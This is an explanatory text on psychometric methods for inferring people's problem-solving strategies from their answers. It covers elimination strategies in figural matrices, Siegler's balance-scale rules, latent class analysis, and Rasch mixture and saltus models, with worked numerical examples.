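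In *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices*, Becker, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 151 students to three versions of a 38-item test, with the same grids in each version. The first version had no answer options, so students assembled the missing figure by clicking on symbols. In the second, the wrong options broke the item's rules, for example by adding shapes down the columns instead of along the rows. In the third, the wrong options changed the right answer's appearance, for example by turning a half circle around. Students also took a working memory test, and 96 of them took a separate intelligence test.

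| | No options | Rule-breaking options | Look-alike options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all items | 44% | 54% | 58% |
| Correct, items with one rule | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Correct, items with five rules | 22% | 37% | 57% |
| Correlation with intelligence test | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with working memory | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Having options to choose from made no real difference on items with one rule but helped a great deal on items with five, as expected if people fall back on elimination when there are too many rules to keep in mind. Guessing can't explain all of the improvement. If 22 percent of students could solve the five-rule items by construction and everyone else guessed among the nine choices (eight figures and "all wrong"), 31 percent would answer correctly. That is not far below the result for rule-breaking options but well below the 57 percent for look-alikes.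 However, the test had only two five-rule items.

The correlations are harder to interpret. They were highest without options, as Becker and colleagues had predicted, but only about 32 students per version took the intelligence test, and the difference between 0.61 and 0.53 was not significant. Surprisingly, the correlation was lowest for the version with rule-breaking options, which most resemble Arendasy and Sommer's remedy. Becker and colleagues point out that guessing was equally easy in both versions with options, so it can't be the only cause of the difference between them. Elimination doesn't explain it well either. The version with rule-breaking options was slightly harder than the one with look-alikes, which suggests people eliminated options less successfully, yet its scores were less related to intelligence. With groups this small, the 0.12 may be largely chance.

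A similar experiment, *Manipulate Me*, used a spatial task with cubes. Scores correlated more strongly with intelligence when people had no options to choose from. With options, the correlation was only 0.17. The researchers suggest the difference arose partly because people couldn't eliminate options, and partly because the version without options had a wider range of item difficulties, which can raise a correlation by itself.

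### A different route or a contaminant?

Some researchers think elimination contaminates scores by changing them for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is supposed to measure. The best evidence for this is Arendasy and Sommer's second study, because it was large and changed the answer options themselves. Becker and colleagues' results suggest how this might happen. Options help most on items with many rules, where strong reasoners would otherwise outscore others. De Winter and colleagues summarize further support from Li and colleagues (2022), who found that working memory was more closely related to scores among people who reported constructive matching than among people who reported elimination.

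On the other view, elimination is another way of using the same ability. The person who eliminated options in the invented item still had to infer two rules. Liu and colleagues' model is built on this view, since it has a single θ per person for both strategies. Jastrzębski, Ciechanowska and Chuderski (2018) concluded that strategy use can't explain away the strong link between working memory and reasoning. Some further support comes from a set of matrices whose developers added the option "none of the answer alternatives is correct" to discourage elimination. If elimination seriously distorted Raven's scores, one might expect these items to reflect general intelligence more strongly than Raven's matrices do. According to *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning*, earlier research found that the two reflect it about equally. But the extra option may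 not stop people from eliminating, since Becker and colleagues included a similar one and their students still seem to have eliminated.

Elimination probably contaminates scores modestly on most tests, and more on items with many rules whose wrong options are easy to discard. Even if it barely changes how a whole group ranks, it could still matter when comparing two people who got the same score by different strategies. If elimination is a contaminant, the person who relied on it should do worse than the other once the options are removed, but if it is another way of using the same ability, they should still do about equally well. Becker and colleagues couldn't check this because each student took only one version. A better study would record people's eye movements on the ordinary version, pair up those who got the same score by different strategies, and then have them all construct their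 answers.

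## The balance-scale task: Siegler's rules and latent class analysis

Strategies are easier to infer from answers alone on the balance-scale task than in mental rotation or matrix reasoning, because the psychologist Robert Siegler chose the balance-scale items so that children using different strategies would give different answers.

Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had described the task in a 1958 book on how children learn to reason. A beam rests on a central support, the fulcrum, and has evenly spaced pegs along both arms. The experimenter puts equally heavy weights on one peg on each side while a pin holds the beam still. The child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level when the pin comes out, and usually gets no feedback. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the fulcrum. The side with the larger product,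 or torque, goes down.

### Four rules and a fifth

Siegler interviewed children about how they solved such problems and, in work published in 1976 and 1981, described four rules. A child using Rule I looks only at the number of weights. Rule II adds that if the numbers are equal, the side with the greater distance goes down. With Rule III, the child always considers both number and distance, but guesses when one side has more weights and the other has the greater distance. Rule IV is the correct method.

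Siegler's items include weight items, where the two sides differ only in the number of weights; distance items, where they differ only in the weights' distance from the fulcrum; and balance items, where they are identical. In conflict items, one side has more weights and the other has the greater distance. The side with more weights goes down in a conflict-weight item, the side with the greater distance goes down in a conflict-distance item, and the beam stays level in a conflict-balance item.

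Suppose the left arm has three weights at distance 1 and the right arm has one weight at distance 4. The torque is 3 on the left and 4 on the right, so the right side goes down. A child using Rule I compares only the number of weights and wrongly says left. Rule II gives the same wrong answer, because a child using it considers distance only when the weights are equal. A child using Rule III guesses among the three possible answers, with a one in three chance of being right. Only Rule IV reliably gives the correct answer.

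Now suppose the left arm has four weights at distance 2 and the right arm has two weights at distance 3. The torques are 8 and 6, so the left side goes down. Children using Rules I and II say left again, and this time they are correct, although they haven't considered distance. Children using Rule III still guess, so they do worse on this item than children using simpler rules. This would be impossible in the Rasch model, where greater ability always makes success more likely.

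Siegler's list of rules turned out to be incomplete. *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* (Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues, 1989) examined the criticism that his method ignores other rules people use. The best known is the addition rule, in which a child adds weight and distance on each side instead of multiplying them. It gives the right answer to both problems above (4 against 5, then 6 against 5), so neither problem can distinguish it from Rule IV. A problem with three weights at distance 2 on the left and one weight at distance 5 on the right can distinguish them. The torques are 6 and 5, but the sums are 5 and 6, so a child who adds gets it wrong, while a child using Rule I gets it right.

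Some children may use a "buggy rule" instead. They imagine moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time, removing a weight at each step, until the two sides match in either weight or distance. Each step takes one from the weight and adds one to the distance, so their sum stays the same and the buggy rule always gives the same answer as the addition rule. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, count both as versions of a "compensation rule". Evidence for one over the other must come from something other than the answers. In *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task*, van der Maas and Jansen (2003) found signs of a buggy rule in children's response times.

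Children using different rules can get the same total score. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, analysed a paper test with five items of each of five types. The addition rule fails on the test's conflict-weight items but works on its other conflict items. The table gives the number of right answers each rule should produce on average.

| Rule | Weight | Distance | Conflict-weight | Conflict-distance | Conflict-balance | Total |
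|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule I | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rule II | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Rule III | 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 15 |
| Addition | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Rule IV | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Rules II and III give the same expected score, but a child using Rule II gets all the conflict-weight items right and the other conflict items wrong, whereas a child using Rule III gets about a third of each type right.

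### Matching children to rules

Siegler used a procedure called rule assessment to assign children to rules. The researcher writes down the answer each rule predicts for every item, then finds the rule that best matches the child's answers. Children sometimes make mistakes when applying a rule, so the researcher allows a certain number of mismatches. If no rule matches well enough, the researcher leaves the child unclassified.

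It is hard to decide how many mismatches to allow. Suppose a test has 24 items and the researcher allows four mismatches. A child who follows Rule II but slips on one item in ten will exceed the limit about one time in twelve, and one who slips on one item in five will exceed it more than half the time. The method provides no reason to choose four mismatches over three or six, which is why Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, called the criterion arbitrary. The method also does not test whether the proposed rules describe the whole group, and it can find only rules that the researcher has already thought of.

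### Latent class analysis

According to Jansen and colleagues, David Rindskopf proposed in 1987 that researchers solve this problem with latent class analysis, the method Geiser and colleagues later applied to the Mental Rotations Test. The model assumes that the population consists of a limited number of unobserved classes. The probability of a child's whole pattern of answers, x, is

P(x) = Σ_c π_c Π_j P(x_j | c)

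Here π_c is the share of the population in class c, and P(x_j | c) is the probability that a member of that class gives answer x_j to item j. Multiplying these probabilities over all items (Π) gives the probability of the pattern within one class. The formula then weights this probability by the size of the class and sums over all classes (Σ). The multiplication assumes local independence, here among members of the same class instead of among people of the same ability. The model does not include ability, so everyone in a class has the same chance of success on a given item.

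Schapiro and McClelland (2009) reprint a latent class solution that Jansen and van der Maas obtained in 2001 from 314 children aged 6 to 10. The children answered three distance items and one item of each of three other types. The table shows the probability of a correct answer in each class.

| Share of children | Distance | Weight | Conflict-weight | Conflict-distance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
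| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Rule I |
| 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Rule II |
| 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | "Rule 0" |

A child might get only one distance item right, get the weight and conflict-weight items right, and miss the conflict-distance item. For the first class, the calculation is 0.52 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 1.00 × 1.00, or 0.0098. The same calculation gives 0.0019 for the second class and 0.0002 for the third, and the three values sum to P(x), 0.0119. The posterior probability that the child belongs to the first class is that class's share of P(x), or 0.82. If the child had got two distance items right, the posterior probability of the second class would have been 0.99. The model replaces Siegler's fixed number of mismatches with a probability that depends on how often members of each class slip.

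The analyst usually estimates the class sizes and answer probabilities by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. A program typically starts from random values and uses them to calculate every child's posterior probabilities. It then updates the class sizes and answer probabilities to match, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. This procedure can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Hofman and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points.

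The program does not label the classes. A researcher has to judge which rule each class represents by comparing the estimated probabilities with those each rule predicts. The first class above matches Rule I almost exactly. The second matches Rule II less closely, because the rule predicts 1.00 on the conflict-weight item and 0.00 on the conflict-distance item, while the estimates are 0.75 and 0.25.

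In a second test given to the same children, the analysis produced separate classes for Rule II (32 percent of the children) and Rule III (21 percent). The average of these two classes, weighted by size, is 0.73 on the conflict-weight item and 0.22 on the conflict-distance item. These values are very close to those for the single class labelled "Rule II" in the first test, so that class was probably a mixture of children using Rules II and III.

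### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class almost always improves the fit, so analysts need a reason to stop. Many use the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 log L + k log N

where L is the likelihood (the probability of all the observed answers under the fitted model), k is the number of parameters and N is the number of people. Lower values are better. In one of the models that Hofman and colleagues fitted to the answers of 779 children, each extra class brought 17 more parameters, which adds 17 × log 779, or 113 points. Going from eight classes to nine improved the first term by 134 points, so BIC fell by 21. A tenth class improved it by only 55, so BIC rose by 58, and they kept nine.

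In *A parametric bootstrap procedure to perform statistical tests in latent class analysis*, Van der Heijden, 't Hart and Dessens call the use of such criteria incorrect because they are based on chi-squared statistics whose behaviour in this setting is unknown. The data are sparse because sixteen items with three possible answers each allow 43 million response patterns, nearly all of which will never occur.

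Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend a parametric bootstrap, which uses simulation in place of the missing theory. To test whether a ninth class is necessary, for example, an analyst can generate several hundred artificial data sets from the fitted eight-class model. Fitting both an eight-class and a nine-class model to each set shows how much a ninth class improves the fit when only eight exist. If the improvement in the real data is larger than in, say, 95 percent of the artificial sets, chance is unlikely to explain it.

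The number of classes can change a study's conclusions. When Jansen and van der Maas analysed their two 2001 tests separately, the share of children using Rule II appeared to fall from 39 to 32 percent, although the children had improved. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the same set of classes to both tests, Rule II use rose, from 39 to 50 percent with the classes from the first test and from 24 to 32 percent with those from the second.

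### What the classes looked like

In their 1997 study, Jansen and van der Maas analysed the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found classes that corresponded to rules, though some weren't Siegler's. None of the classes used Rule IV, and those between the simple and advanced rules were hard to identify. (The study also tested a neural network, and Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, continued that work, which Thomas Shultz and Yoshio Takane disputed.)

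The same two researchers tested 905 people aged 5 to 19 for *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002). People of different ages used different rules. Use of Rule I and the compensation rule was stable from one part of the test to another, but children using Rule II sometimes alternated between it and Rule III, and those using Rule III sometimes switched to Rule II or the compensation rule. The compensation rule was one of the most common rules from age 11, while Rule IV was rare. People in one unexpected class predicted that the side with the weights closer to the fulcrum would go down.

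Jan Boom, Herbert Hoijtink and Saskia Kunnen also applied latent class analysis to the task in 2001, in an article whose title raises the question of whether the results are classes, strategies or rules. In *A Connectionist Model of a Continuous Developmental Transition*, Schapiro (2009) lists them among the researchers who suggested rules beyond Siegler's four.

If the classes are real strategies, they should predict something besides the answers used to find them. Jansen and colleagues trained 420 children who used Rule I or Rule II. Items designed to draw attention to what a child had been ignoring changed Rule I users' answers but not Rule II users' answers. Feedback on mistakes changed both groups, but two weeks later the change had lasted only in Rule I users. This supports treating the two groups differently, although children at two points on a continuous path of development might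 also respond differently to the same training.

Response times fit Rule II less well. A child using it should ignore distance whenever the numbers of weights differ, but Rule II users took unexpectedly long on conflict items. Van der Maas and Jansen therefore redefined Rule II so that the child always notices the distance but doesn't always use it correctly. This makes Rule II harder to distinguish from Rule III, and Jansen and colleagues later doubted whether Rule III was a proper rule.

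### Rules or weights?

Thomas et al. (2009) discuss a long debate over whether the rules cause children's answers or merely describe them. Much of it concerns a 1986 finding by Ralph Ferretti and Earl Butterfield that children are more likely to answer in line with an advanced rule when the torques on the two sides differ greatly. The size of this difference should not affect a child using Rule I or II on a conflict item. Jansen and van der Maas argued that only extreme differences matter, while Schapiro sees a steady trend across the whole range.

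The 2001 experiment also tested whether children move suddenly from Rule I to Rule II. The children answered a series of distance items in which the difference in distance grew step by step and then shrank. Of the 314 children, 26 switched to correct answers partway through and kept giving them, as if they had discovered Rule II. Another 7 switched but later went back to their old answers, at a smaller difference than the one at which they had first switched. The theory of sudden change predicts both patterns. However, 9 children also "jumped" in a control series where only the color of the weights changed, and Schapiro and McClelland point out that most jumps in the main series happened at small differences. That looks more like a slight increase in sensitivity to distance than the discovery of a rule.

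Hofman and colleagues put the alternative into a model without rules. Each child has a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how much the number of weights counts compared with distance:

S = α × (difference in weights) + (1 − α) × (difference in distance)

Both differences are left minus right. The child says left if S is above a personal threshold, right if S is below the negative of that threshold, and level otherwise. Two children with slightly different values of α can therefore give opposite answers. For the problem with three weights at distance 1 against one at distance 4, S is 2α − 3(1 − α). If both children have thresholds below 0.25, a child with an α of 0.65 gets 0.25 and says left, as a Rule I user would, while a child with an α of 0.55 gets −0.25 and correctly says right.

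The model can also reproduce whole rules. With an α of 1, the child ignores distance, as in Rule I. With an α of 0.9 and a very low threshold, distance decides the answer when both sides have the same number of weights but rarely matters otherwise, as in Rule II. An α of 0.5 with a threshold near zero gives the addition rule.

The researchers also compared two latent class models. In the rule-based model, all items of the same type are equally hard for everyone in a class. In the hybrid model, the probability of each answer can also depend on the difference in torque. They fitted both to paper tests from 779 participants in the 2002 study and to answers from 566 children who played an online version in Math Garden, a Dutch practice program.

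| | Paper test | Online game |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 9 | 4 |
| BIC, rule-based model | 12,152 | 9,510 |
| BIC, hybrid model | 12,315 | 9,461 |
| Average posterior probability of a child's assigned class | 0.56 to 0.95 | 0.58 to 0.64 |

The rule-based model was better for the paper test. Six of its nine classes matched recognisable rules: Rules I, II and IV, the addition rule, the rule that the closer weights go down, and a rule in which distance counted more than weight. The hybrid was better for the online game, where no class matched Rule I, II or IV. Hofman and colleagues chose the number of classes using the hybrid and tried the rule-based model only with that number, so a rule-based model with more or fewer classes might have done better.

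They also concluded that most children taking the paper test clearly belonged to one of the known rules. This is convincing for Rule I, where the average posterior probability was 0.95. It was only 0.65 for both Rule II and addition, so a child assigned to either class has about a one in three chance of belonging to another. When they analysed the conflict-distance items on their own, even the class that looked like Rule I or II did better when the torques differed more.

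Hofman and colleagues did not include the weighted-sum model in the BIC comparison. They fitted it to each child's answers to the conflict items and looked at how α varied. If children differed only by degree, the values should have had a single peak. On the paper test, 36 percent of children had an α of 1, and most of the rest were near 0.5. The peak at 1 is weaker evidence for a rule than it looks, because a child with a somewhat lower α might also choose the side with more weights on every item. But differences of degree alone can't easily explain two separate groups. In the online game, only 4 percent had an α of 1 and most children were near 0.5.

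The difference between the two data sets may come from the testing conditions. Online, children had 20 seconds per item, learned at once whether they were right, and earned more for fast answers, all of which could encourage them to judge by feel. They were also younger on average, and many had already answered hundreds of items, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Even after all that practice with feedback, no class of children used Rule IV.

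Rule I therefore seems to be a distinct strategy, at least when children work on paper without feedback. The evidence for Rule II as a separate rule is weaker, and children between Rule II and Rule IV may be switching rules, guessing or weighing both cues. Latent class analysis can't distinguish these possibilities by itself, because it represents every difference between children as a difference between classes. Two children who use the same strategy with different skill can end up in different classes.

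## Mixture item response models: separate item difficulties for each strategy

Latent class analysis splits the users of one strategy into several classes because it gives everyone in a class the same chance of success on a given item. Suppose that everyone who takes Mislevy and Verhelst's three-item rotation test turns the object mentally, half of them with ability −1 and half with ability 1. The weaker half get the items right with probabilities of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, and the stronger half with probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. A single class would have to use the averages, 0.69, 0.50 and 0.31, which imply that 11 percent of people get all three items right, when 17 percent actually do. Adding a second class fixes the fit, but only by separating the stronger half from the weaker half, and covering a realistic spread of ability may take three or four classes.

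Rost's physics test shows how this can hide a difference in kind. A single Rasch model fitted the data badly. Six of the ten items departed from it, and the items' relative difficulty differed between high and low scorers. Latent class analysis with two or three classes didn't explain why, since the classes differed only in how well people did, and the items had the same order of difficulty in each. The middle class split into the theoretically and practically oriented groups only when Rost allowed a fourth class. Rost considered this typical of achievement tests, where the first three or four classes usually represent levels of ability.

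### A Rasch model inside each class

Rost's solution was to let people within a class differ in ability. Each class c has its own difficulty for each item j, written b_jc, and its members follow a Rasch model:

P(correct) = exp(θ − b_jc) / (1 + exp(θ − b_jc))

This is a mixture item response model. With one class it is the ordinary Rasch model, and if everyone within each class has the same ability it becomes latent class analysis.

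The model needs some way to handle θ, which nobody observes. Rost used the property that Rasch valued most: among people with the same total, ability has no influence on which items they got right. The probability of a whole pattern of answers x, with r right answers, therefore splits into parts:

P(x) = Σ_c π_c × P(r | c) × P(x | r, c)

Here π_c is the share of people in class c, and P(r | c) is the share of that class who score r. The last part is the probability of this pattern among members of the class who score r, and it depends only on the difficulties. To calculate it, one adds up the difficulties of the items the person got right, takes exp of minus that sum, and divides by the total of the same quantity over every pattern with r right answers.

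In the rotation test, items 1, 2 and 3 have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for people who turn the object, and 2, 0.5 and −1 for people who compare features. A person who scores two has missed one item. Among turners with that score, 9 percent miss item 1, 24 percent miss item 2 and 67 percent miss item 3. Among comparers, 79 percent miss item 1, 18 percent miss item 2 and 4 percent miss item 3. These percentages don't depend on ability, so an analyst can use the missed item to compare how likely the two strategies are without knowing how able the person is.

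Rost made no assumption about the distribution of ability, and estimated the share of each class at each score directly from the data. With two classes and ten items, his model has 37 parameters, 18 of which only describe how the scores are distributed. Frick, Strobl and colleagues (2011), in *Flexible Rasch mixture models with package psychomix*, offer a version with fewer parameters, which Rost and Matthias von Davier had proposed in 1995. It describes the scores in each class with two parameters, one for their location and one for their spread. Frick, Strobl and colleagues point out that this choice is harmless in an ordinary Rasch model but can change the estimated difficulties when there are two or more classes.

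Assuming so little about ability also has a drawback. A score of zero and a perfect score can each come from only one response pattern, so the pattern adds no information beyond the score. Rost left out people with these scores, so 18 percent of the adults in the physics study (150 with nothing right and 8 with everything right) belonged to no class.

Two classes were now enough to describe the rest, instead of four. One class, with 46 percent of the adults, found the theoretical items easier, and the other, with 36 percent, the practical ones. However, the four-class solution without abilities still fitted better on Akaike's information criterion, which works like BIC but adds two points per parameter whatever the sample size. Rost took this as a sign that the test didn't quite follow a Rasch model even within the classes.

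### Estimating the model

Rost estimated the model with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, the alternating procedure that analysts also use for latent class analysis. The first step of each round calculates the posterior probability of each class for each pattern of answers, and divides the people who gave that pattern between the classes in proportion. If 100 people gave a pattern and the posterior probabilities are 0.28 and 0.72, 28 of them count towards the first class and 72 towards the second. The second step fits a separate Rasch model to each class, treating these counts, which can be fractional, as if they were observed, and updates the class sizes and score shares. The analyst still has to try several random starts and compare models with different numbers of classes.

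In one of Rost's simulations, 1,800 artificial test-takers answered ten items, and the order of difficulty for half the test-takers was the reverse of the order for the other half. The differences cancelled out, leaving each item with between 879 and 922 right answers, so a single Rasch model made all ten look about equally hard. When set to find two classes, the algorithm recovered both sets of difficulties from a random start in 50 rounds. This is close to the best case, because the difficulty orders were exact opposites, the groups were equal in size and the data followed the model.

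### Letting theory set the difficulties

As in latent class analysis, the analyst has to interpret Rost's classes after estimating them. Mislevy and Verhelst instead started with a list of strategies and a theory of what makes an item hard under each, then used test-takers' answers to estimate which strategy each person was using.

Their model expresses difficulty as a weighted sum of an item's features, an approach they took from the psychologist Gerhard Fischer. Fischer had explained the difficulty of calculus problems by how often each one required each of seven rules of differentiation. Mislevy and Verhelst gave each strategy its own list of features:

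Difficulty by turning = 1 × (angle / 60°) − 2

Difficulty by comparing = 1.5 × (number of features) − 2.5

An item with an angle of 60 degrees and three features to match has a difficulty of −1 when solved by turning and 2 when solved by comparing. The first formula has some support, since earlier research found that the log-odds of success (θ − b in the Rasch model) change roughly linearly with the angle. The specific numbers are invented. In a real study, the analyst might take only the features from the theory and estimate their weights.

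Theory can also make up for limited data. Three items have eight possible patterns of answers and so provide seven independent frequencies. Rost's model with two classes would need nine parameters, so it can't be fitted to this test. Mislevy and Verhelst's version has only five unknowns if both groups have a standard normal distribution of ability (mean 0, standard deviation 1): two weights and two constants in the formulas, and the share of people using each strategy.

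The main risk is that the theory is wrong. If the list leaves out a strategy, the model still assigns the people who use it posterior probabilities for the strategies on the list. Siegler's rule assessment had the same weakness, though it could leave a child unclassified. Mislevy and Verhelst included a class of random guessers in their simulation, which is one way to catch people who fit no other class. An exploratory model is more likely to find an unexpected class, such as the people who thought the side with the closer weights would go down. A reasonable compromise is to fit both kinds of model and see how much worse the theory-based one fits.

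### The rotation example in full

In Mislevy and Verhelst's example, three quarters of people turn the object and one quarter compare features. Someone who misses item 1 but gets items 2 and 3 right has probably compared features. The calculation assumes that ability is standard normal in both groups and takes three steps.

The first step is to find the probability of the pattern at each level of ability. For a turner of ability 0, the chance of missing item 1 (0.27) times the chances of getting the other two right (0.50 and 0.27) is 0.036. For turners of ability −1 and 1, the probability is 0.016 and 0.044. For a comparer, it is 0.087 at ability −1, 0.243 at 0 and 0.401 at 1.

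Next, average over all abilities, giving more weight to the common ones near 0 than to the rare ones far from it. The average likelihood of the pattern is about 0.031 for turners and 0.238 for comparers. (Rost's formula gives the same figures by another route. About 34 percent of turners score two and 9 percent of those miss item 1, while for comparers the figures are 30 and 79 percent.)

Finally, we multiply each average by the share of people using that strategy. This gives 0.75 × 0.031 = 0.023 for turning and 0.25 × 0.238 = 0.060 for comparing. The total is 0.083, so the posterior probability is 0.060 / 0.083 = 0.72 for comparing and 0.28 for turning.

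The same steps give a result for every pattern.

| Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Average likelihood, turning | Average likelihood, comparing | Posterior probability of comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.158 | 0.201 | 0.30 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 0.228 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.23 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0.031 | 0.331 | 0.78 |
| right | right | wrong | 0.228 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
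| right | wrong | right | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.17 |
| wrong | right | right | 0.031 | 0.238 | 0.72 |
| right | right | right | 0.158 | 0.074 | 0.13 |

Anyone who gets item 1 right and item 3 wrong is almost certainly a turner, but no response pattern identifies a comparer with nearly as much confidence, partly because comparers are rarer. An analyst who labelled people as comparers whenever the posterior probability exceeded one half would find 57 percent of the comparers and wrongly include 6 percent of the turners. Overall, 85 percent of the labels would be right, compared with 75 percent if everyone were labelled a turner.

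The probabilities in the top and bottom rows are somewhat doubtful. Rost's method would leave these people unassigned. The model here can assign them probabilities only because it assumes that both groups have the same distribution of ability, so comparers score lower on this particular test. If comparers were somewhat more able, a perfect score would be weaker evidence against comparing, or even evidence for it.

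The table also shows why the EM algorithm divides each person between the classes instead of assigning them to the likelier one. Both patterns that make comparing the likelier strategy have item 1 wrong. If only people with those patterns counted as comparers, no comparer would have solved item 1, and its estimated difficulty for them would be infinite instead of 2.

The model also estimates each person's ability under each strategy. The person who missed only item 1 has an expected ability of 0.32 if they turned the object and 0.50 if they compared features, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 in both cases. Three answers give little information about how well somebody carries out a strategy, even when the strategy is known.

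### Items that separate strategies

All of this depends on the items having opposite orders of difficulty under the two strategies. If the same features are rearranged so that the smallest angle goes with one feature and the largest with three, item 1 is the easiest and item 3 the hardest under both strategies. With everything else unchanged, no pattern of answers then raises the probability of comparing from its starting value of 0.25 to above 0.33.

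To identify strategies, Mislevy and Verhelst therefore want items that are hard under one strategy and easy under another, but ordinary test construction tends to remove such items. The original three items show why. Success on item 1 correlates 0.14 with success on item 3 among turners and 0.11 among comparers, because abler people do better on both items. In the mixed population, the correlation is −0.05. Test developers usually want every item to correlate positively with the others, so they would probably drop one of these two.

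Existing tests are therefore poorly suited to detecting strategies. Mislevy and Verhelst thought it more promising to compare a person's scores across several conventional tests, which applies the same logic to whole tests instead of items. They recommended their own approach when the decision about a person depends more on strategy than on overall proficiency.

Mislevy and Verhelst discuss one such case, an experiment by Dedre and Donald Gentner on two common analogies for electric circuits. Some people think of current as flowing water, which helps with combinations of batteries but suggests a wrong answer for resistors in parallel. Others picture a crowd pushing through turnstiles, which helps with resistors but not with batteries. This kind of theory predicts which type of problem should be harder for each group, but not the exact difficulties. A mixture model can use that predicted order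 of difficulty as its constraint. With enough problems of each type, a teacher could estimate which analogy a student was using and choose the next lesson to suit.

### Wilson's saltus model

Mark Wilson's saltus model, from the Latin for "leap", lies somewhere between the exploratory approach and a full theory of difficulty. Wilson developed it in the 1980s for abilities that grow in stages. The analyst sorts the items into types beforehand, and each latent class represents a stage of development. Instead of having separate difficulties for every item, a class differs from the others by one shift per type:

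Difficulty of an item in a class = the item's basic difficulty + the shift for its type in that class

The saltus model needs fewer parameters than Rost's model. With three stages and a balance-scale test of 25 items in five types, Rost's model would require 72 difficulties after fixing the scale in each class, while the saltus model would require 24 difficulties and 8 shifts.

A shift in item difficulty can favor either the more advanced or the less advanced class. Children at Siegler's lower levels answer conflict-weight items correctly for the wrong reason, so those items are easier at the lower stages. Mislevy and Wilson (1996), in *Marginal maximum likelihood estimation for a psychometric model of discontinuous development*, say the model can represent such reversals, as well as sudden jumps that affect only some types of item. *The Saltus Model*, a 2004 explanation written with Wilson's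 help, includes an analysis in which four items were harder for the abler class because what these people had learned led them to a wrong method.

Allowing only one shift per type makes the classes easier to interpret than Rost's, because the analyst has specified in advance which items should differ in difficulty between classes. It also makes the model miss any strategy whose effects don't follow the item types. Each person has a probability of being at each stage, but by convention researchers report only the most probable stage, which hides the people for whom two stages are about equally likely.

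### Response times on real spatial tests

The rotation test was hypothetical, but Mislevy, Wingersky and colleagues (1990) later applied the idea to real data in *Resolving Mixtures of Strategies in Spatial Visualization Tasks*. They fitted a mixture model to people's performance on tasks they could solve either by mental rotation or by a rule that needs no spatial imagery. They again assumed that each person used one strategy for every task, but discussed how to relax this assumption.

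They used response times rather than right and wrong answers. A mixture model works the same way with times, except that each strategy must predict how long an answer takes. Suppose four items have angles of 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees. Turners need 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds on average, comparers need 2.5 seconds for each item, and individual times vary around these averages with a standard deviation of one second. If somebody gets all four items right in 2.4, 2.6, 2.3 and 2.7 seconds, those times are about nine times as probable under comparing as under turning. If a quarter of people compare, the posterior probability that this person compares is 0.75.

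That is slightly more than the best-chosen pattern of two right answers could achieve in the example above, and it comes from a person who made no mistakes. On easy items, where nearly everyone is right, response times may be the only evidence of strategy. The results from real tasks therefore support the mixture approach in general, but they can't show that right and wrong answers alone would have been enough to sort people by strategy.

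### Comparing difficulty and ability between classes

Even after a model has separated two strategies, its estimates often can't show which group is abler or which strategy makes a given item harder. A Rasch model depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to everyone's ability and to every item's difficulty changes none of its predictions. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point. This choice doesn't affect any comparison when there is only one class, but two classes need two zero points, and nothing in the answers links them.

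Rost fixed the scale by requiring the item difficulties in each class to add up to zero. In the rotation example, the difficulties for turning (−1, 0 and 1) already do. Those for comparing (2, 0.5 and −1) average 0.5, so we would subtract 0.5 from each to get 1.5, 0 and −1.5. We would also subtract 0.5 from every comparer's ability to keep the predictions the same.

| | Equal average ability | Difficulties sum to zero |
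|---|---|---|
| Average ability of turners | 0 | 0 |
| Average ability of comparers | 0 | −0.5 |
| Difficulty of item 2 by turning | 0 | 0 |
| Difficulty of item 2 by comparing | 0.5 | 0 |

The groups are equally able on the first scale, but item 2 is harder for comparers. On the second scale, comparers are less able and item 2 is equally hard for both groups. Any given pattern of answers has the same probability under both versions, so no amount of data could distinguish between them.

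An analyst can safely compare differences in item difficulty within a class. Item 3 is 2 units harder than item 1 for turners and 3 units easier for comparers, wherever the zero points are. Comparing item difficulties directly across classes requires an assumption that links their scales, for example that the groups have the same average ability, as in the worked example, or that some item is equally difficult for both. The saltus model also needs such an assumption, because an equal shift in every item type would look the same as a change in that stage's average ability. The analyst therefore has to pick one type and assume that it doesn't shift.

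In other uses of these models, such an assumption can be reasonable. For example, if two groups of students differ only in whether they have learned one topic, items on other topics can serve as the link. The assumption is harder to defend when the groups differ in strategy. If one person solves an item by rotating a mental image and another by checking a list of features, it isn't clear what it would mean for the item to be equally demanding for both, as opposed to both having the same chance of getting it right. Mislevy and Verhelst claimed only that proficiencies can be meaningfully compared between people who use the same strategy.

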